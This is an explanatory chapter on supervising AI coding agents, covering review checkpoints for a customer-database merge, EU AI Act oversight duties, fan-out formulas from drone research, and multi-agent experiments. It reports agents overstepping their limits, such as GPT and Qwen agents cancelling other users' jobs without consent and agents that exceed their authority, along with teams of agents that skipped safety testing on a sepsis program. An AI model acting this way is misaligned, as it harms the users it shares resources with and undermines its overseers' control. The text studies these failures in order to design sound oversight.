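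Three questions help decide where a review belongs: whether anyone can undo the action, how far the harm would spread, and how uncertain the agent or the developer is about what to do. Anthropic's scale for harm combines the first two. It runs from 0 for a reversible change to a local scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. For the database job, the questions lead to a schedule like this:

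| Step | Can anyone undo it? | Whom would a mistake affect? | How uncertain is it? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer table | Nothing changes, but a leak would be permanent | Customers, if their data got out | Low | No approval, but the agent cannot read other tables or send data outside |
| Merge records in a copy where names and email addresses match | Yes | Nobody yet | Low | A program counts the records and looks for lost phone numbers, and the developer checks a sample |
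| Decide on the 31 pairs whose names differ | Yes | Nobody yet | High | The support manager goes through them in one batch |
| Convert the dates in the copy | Yes | Nobody yet | High for dates such as 03/04/2025 | The billing tests run, and the developer sees a list of ambiguous dates |
| Replace the live table | Only partly, because restoring a backup loses newer edits | Support staff, billing and every customer | Low by this stage | The agent stops until the developer has reviewed the merges and test results and tried out the backup |
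| Delete the old table | No | Anyone who later needs the old records | Low | The agent has no permission to do this, and the developer does it a month later |

The developer makes one decision about the live table, while they can still refuse. Approving all 412 merges individually, at 20 seconds each, would take over two hours. The agent doesn't need to interrupt immediately just because it is uncertain, since the ambiguous dates can wait in a list while it works on a copy. An irreversible step needs a checkpoint even when everyone feels sure about it.

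Before opening the agent's summary, the developer could write down roughly how many customers they expect to remain. If they expected a few hundred merges and the table has shrunk by half, they will notice the difference. Without that estimate, a fluent summary might persuade them that the figure is normal. A colleague could also add three false merges to the review list, but not to the table. If the developer misses all three, someone else should do the review. The checks should include the records of what the agent accessed and changed, because users generally judge the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

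A team can judge its checkpoints by their results, which a count of approvals would not measure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort it takes, and whether the system recovers.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require effective human oversight of AI systems classed as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally fall within that class, while one that merges duplicate customer records probably would not.

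According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people who oversee such a system must be able to watch for anomalies and interpret its outputs. They must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the system's outputs. Dhanorkar and colleagues add that overseers need to understand the system's limitations, and warn that the shortcuts their developers used may conflict with these duties. A company whose reviewers approve nearly every request within seconds would struggle to show that they are alert to automation bias.

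The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

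## Working with several agents or several people at once

Suppose the database job grows, so that one agent merges duplicates, a second converts the dates, and a third updates the billing code. The support manager can tell which records belong to the same person, and the finance manager knows why the audit table exists. Including the developer, there are now six partners, and a mismatch can arise within any of the 15 pairs.

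Nobody can follow all of this work, so the partners have to rely on transactive memory, or knowing who knows what. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) treats memory as one of three systems that a group of people and AI agents needs, along with attention and reasoning. Members have to recognise one another's knowledge and skills and keep coordinating them as they change. This is a research agenda, not a tested result, but agents make the problem practical because a new session has only the information in its files, whereas a colleague remembers who explained the audit table last year.

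When people or agents don't remember who knows what, a short directory can supply that information. It should list who knows about a topic separately from who can decide on it, because the person with the facts may not have the authority.

| Question | Who knows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Do these two records belong to one customer? | Support manager | Support manager |
| Does anyone still need this table? | Finance manager | Developer, after asking the finance manager |
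| Which date format does billing accept? | Billing agent, which has read the code | Developer |
| Is the merged copy ready to go live? | Each agent knows about its own part | Developer |

The last row is the hardest, because nobody yet has the knowledge that the decision needs.

### How many agents one person can handle

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines fan-out, a simple estimate used in robotics, in terms of two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again.

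fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 5 minutes, one person can handle 20 / 5 + 1 = 5 agents. After helping one agent, the person spends 5 minutes on each of the other four and returns to the first just as its 20 minutes run out.

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, regaining the context, planning what to do and expressing the plan to the robot. They think regaining the context probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If regaining the context adds 5 minutes to each switch, fan-out falls to 20 / 10 + 1 = 3 agents. A good status note that cut those 5 minutes to 1 would raise fan-out to 4.

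The formula also assumes that the person notices at once when a robot needs help and is free to give it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the person is busy with another agent, or has lost track and does not know it needs attention. If each agent waits 10 minutes on average, the estimate falls again, to 20 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 2.

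Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, most of them pilots or members of the military, who each supervised four simulated drones. Lost awareness caused far more waiting than queues did, accounting for 63 per cent of all waiting time when the mission needed few changes of plan and 72 per cent when it needed many. Including the delays lowered the estimated limit by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software that helped people manage the schedule. The drop was smallest with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

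One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. This made matters worse, because people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak. The lower limits come from putting the measured delays into the formula. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment did not test whether people would have coped better with two.

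### Why the formula fits coding agents only roughly

Fan-out was designed for similar machines doing independent jobs, but the three database agents' jobs depend on each other. A change to the date format can break the billing code, so fixing one agent's work may create work for another.

Neglect time is also hard to observe. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. A coding agent that has misread the goal can likewise produce working code for hours, and its supervisor may think it needs no attention.

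The longer an agent works alone, the more there is to review. Suppose every 4 minutes of an agent's work takes 1 minute to check. An agent left alone for 20 minutes then needs 5 minutes of checking, and one left alone for 4 hours needs an hour. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle, is five in both cases. Longer runs let the supervisor switch between agents less often, but they let one person handle many more agents only if checking takes a smaller share of the time, for example because a program does most of it.

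Waiting, however, is often less harmful in software. A drone may fly into danger while it waits, but a coding agent that stops to ask a question merely finishes later. A developer may therefore sensibly run more agents than the formula allows and leave some idle, provided the agents stop when they need help. The formula is more useful for showing which delay to reduce than for choosing an exact number of agents.

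### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Adding people creates a different problem, because each may have an agent that serves only them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios with simulated users. In one, a single agent served all the users. In the other, each user had an agent, and the agents could message each other. The users had different goals but shared a limited resource: a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

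Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. The table gives the figures for Claude Opus 5, one of five models tested. The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who lost theirs.

| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped the separate agents |
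|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Firmer booking instructions |
| Group order or booking | Met one user's special request about twice as often | – | A block on paying before reading all messages |

Many agents did nothing when users shared a computing budget. With four users, 82 per cent of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents took some action, but only 25 per cent did with sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between about four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group score does not reveal behaviour that real users would resent.

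In the clinic, the agents often had the information but failed to use it. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and Opus 5 failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. The agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling them to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the success rate from 71 to 95 per cent.

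Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, probably because they still shared the patients' notes and the calendar. A shared record can therefore replace much of the conversation between agents, but teams without messages achieved almost nothing in the computing budget task, which had no such record.

The group orders failed for a simpler reason, which is that the agent placing the order often paid before reading the special request. That agent had been sent the request in at least 94 per cent of completed orders but had read it before paying in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases to test remedies. Rerunning Opus 5's cases without changes met the request in 45.5 per cent of them, and letting only a lead agent pay raised this only slightly, to 47.4 per cent. Blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1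 per cent.

A lead is not a general cure, then. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding one without guidance lowered Opus 5's result from 65 to 38 per cent. When the researchers told the agents which changes mattered most, they did well even without a lead. (The single agent never received that list, so it is no surprise that some of the improved teams beat it.)

The single agent also had the advantage of seeing every user's request. This helps when people are willing to share their information, but patients or rival departments may not be. Real users could also bargain, complain or tell their agents to back down, which the simulated users could not do in the same way. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how current agents treat each other, but weaker evidence of what their users would accept.

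### When every part has an owner and the whole has none

Agents that share a goal can also fail each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided a software job among eight coders. One job was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

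No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, even a program that chose patients perfectly would cost an average of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much to favour safety over cost, and the teams usually gave safety less weight than the single agent did. The share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with the model Mythos Preview, but only about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

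Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the single agent and the team to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. With Mythos Preview, each coder on a team finished its assigned part, but the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent's catch rate was 24 points higher than the team's. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

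They then tried several changes to the team, both on this job and on a second one, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The figures show how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score.

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification written by the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
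| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead had to make sure that the whole program was safe and could change any file. The specification seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part, though it did not lead the agents to test more. That difference would explain why the safety lead and the specification worked best together. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers looked for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was responsible for the whole program.

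The explanation is much weaker for the news recommender, where controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the single agent's advantage only from 12.4 to 10.4 points, and a safety lead alone made almost no difference. The language model that judged whether the agents had done these things also knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its judgement. The experiments used only Claude models and no human participants. Higher safety scores also meant higher costs, because treating more patients costs more.

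### How much each agent should decide

Evidence about real supervisors comes from research on drones. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had 41 people each work with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along several routes. The person or the agents labelled each target as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the person then chose a safe route for a convoy. Each person flew four five-minute missions, and the agents did a different share of the labelling in each.

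| Who labelled the targets | Correct targets | Workload score | Stress score | People who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, without help | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 |
| The person, with a suggestion | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| The agent, once the person confirmed | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 |
| The agent, unless the person changed it | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 |

When the agent only suggested an answer, people saved almost no effort because they still had to study the picture and enter an answer. Having the agent fill in the answer for them to confirm lowered workload and stress and helped them get about one more target right per mission. Letting the agent decide did equally well on these measures, but people then left more of its mislabelled targets uncorrected. Rebensky and colleagues therefore favour having the agent ask for confirmation.

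That advice may not hold for a long day of supervision. Each mission had only about two dozen targets, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests mounted up. There were too few wrong routes to rank the four methods, and because everyone had four drones, the experiment does not show how the best method changes with the number of agents. Other studies have mixed results on how much agents should do alone. Gupta and colleagues cite some in which people found highly autonomous agents easier to work with and one whose results favoured a moderate level. In others, people with weak spatial skills gained the most from extra autonomy.

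### Setting up the larger database job

The drone experiments are the better guide to a supervisor's attention when overseeing many agents, because they involved real people, although the machines were much simpler than current agents. The two studies from 2026 had no real users but did use current agents, so they are more informative about how the agents will behave toward each other.

Regaining context should take similar effort here, because that effort depends mostly on the person. The developer could have all three agents report in the same short form and read the reports at natural breaks in the work. For the 31 pairs of records whose names differ, each agent could fill in its proposed answer on the report and put the evidence beside it, so the support manager only has to confirm or change the answer. Routine merges in the copy need no confirmation.

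The agents also need a single order of priority from someone with the authority to set it. If the billing tests and the date conversion compete for the same test server, the instruction "billing tests first" resolves the conflict more reliably than asking three agents to cooperate. When a decision depends on messages from several partners, software should block the action until the agent responsible has read them. For example, the program that replaces the live table could stay locked while that agent has an unread message about the merge.

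Finally, someone has to test the whole result. One agent could run the billing tests on the combined copy, compare the customer count before and after, and check for unexpected changes to tables. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their safety lead access to every file. But agents sometimes exceed their authority, so this one should be able to change only the copy. It can be responsible for finding and fixing faults there, while the developer remains responsible for the decision to go live.
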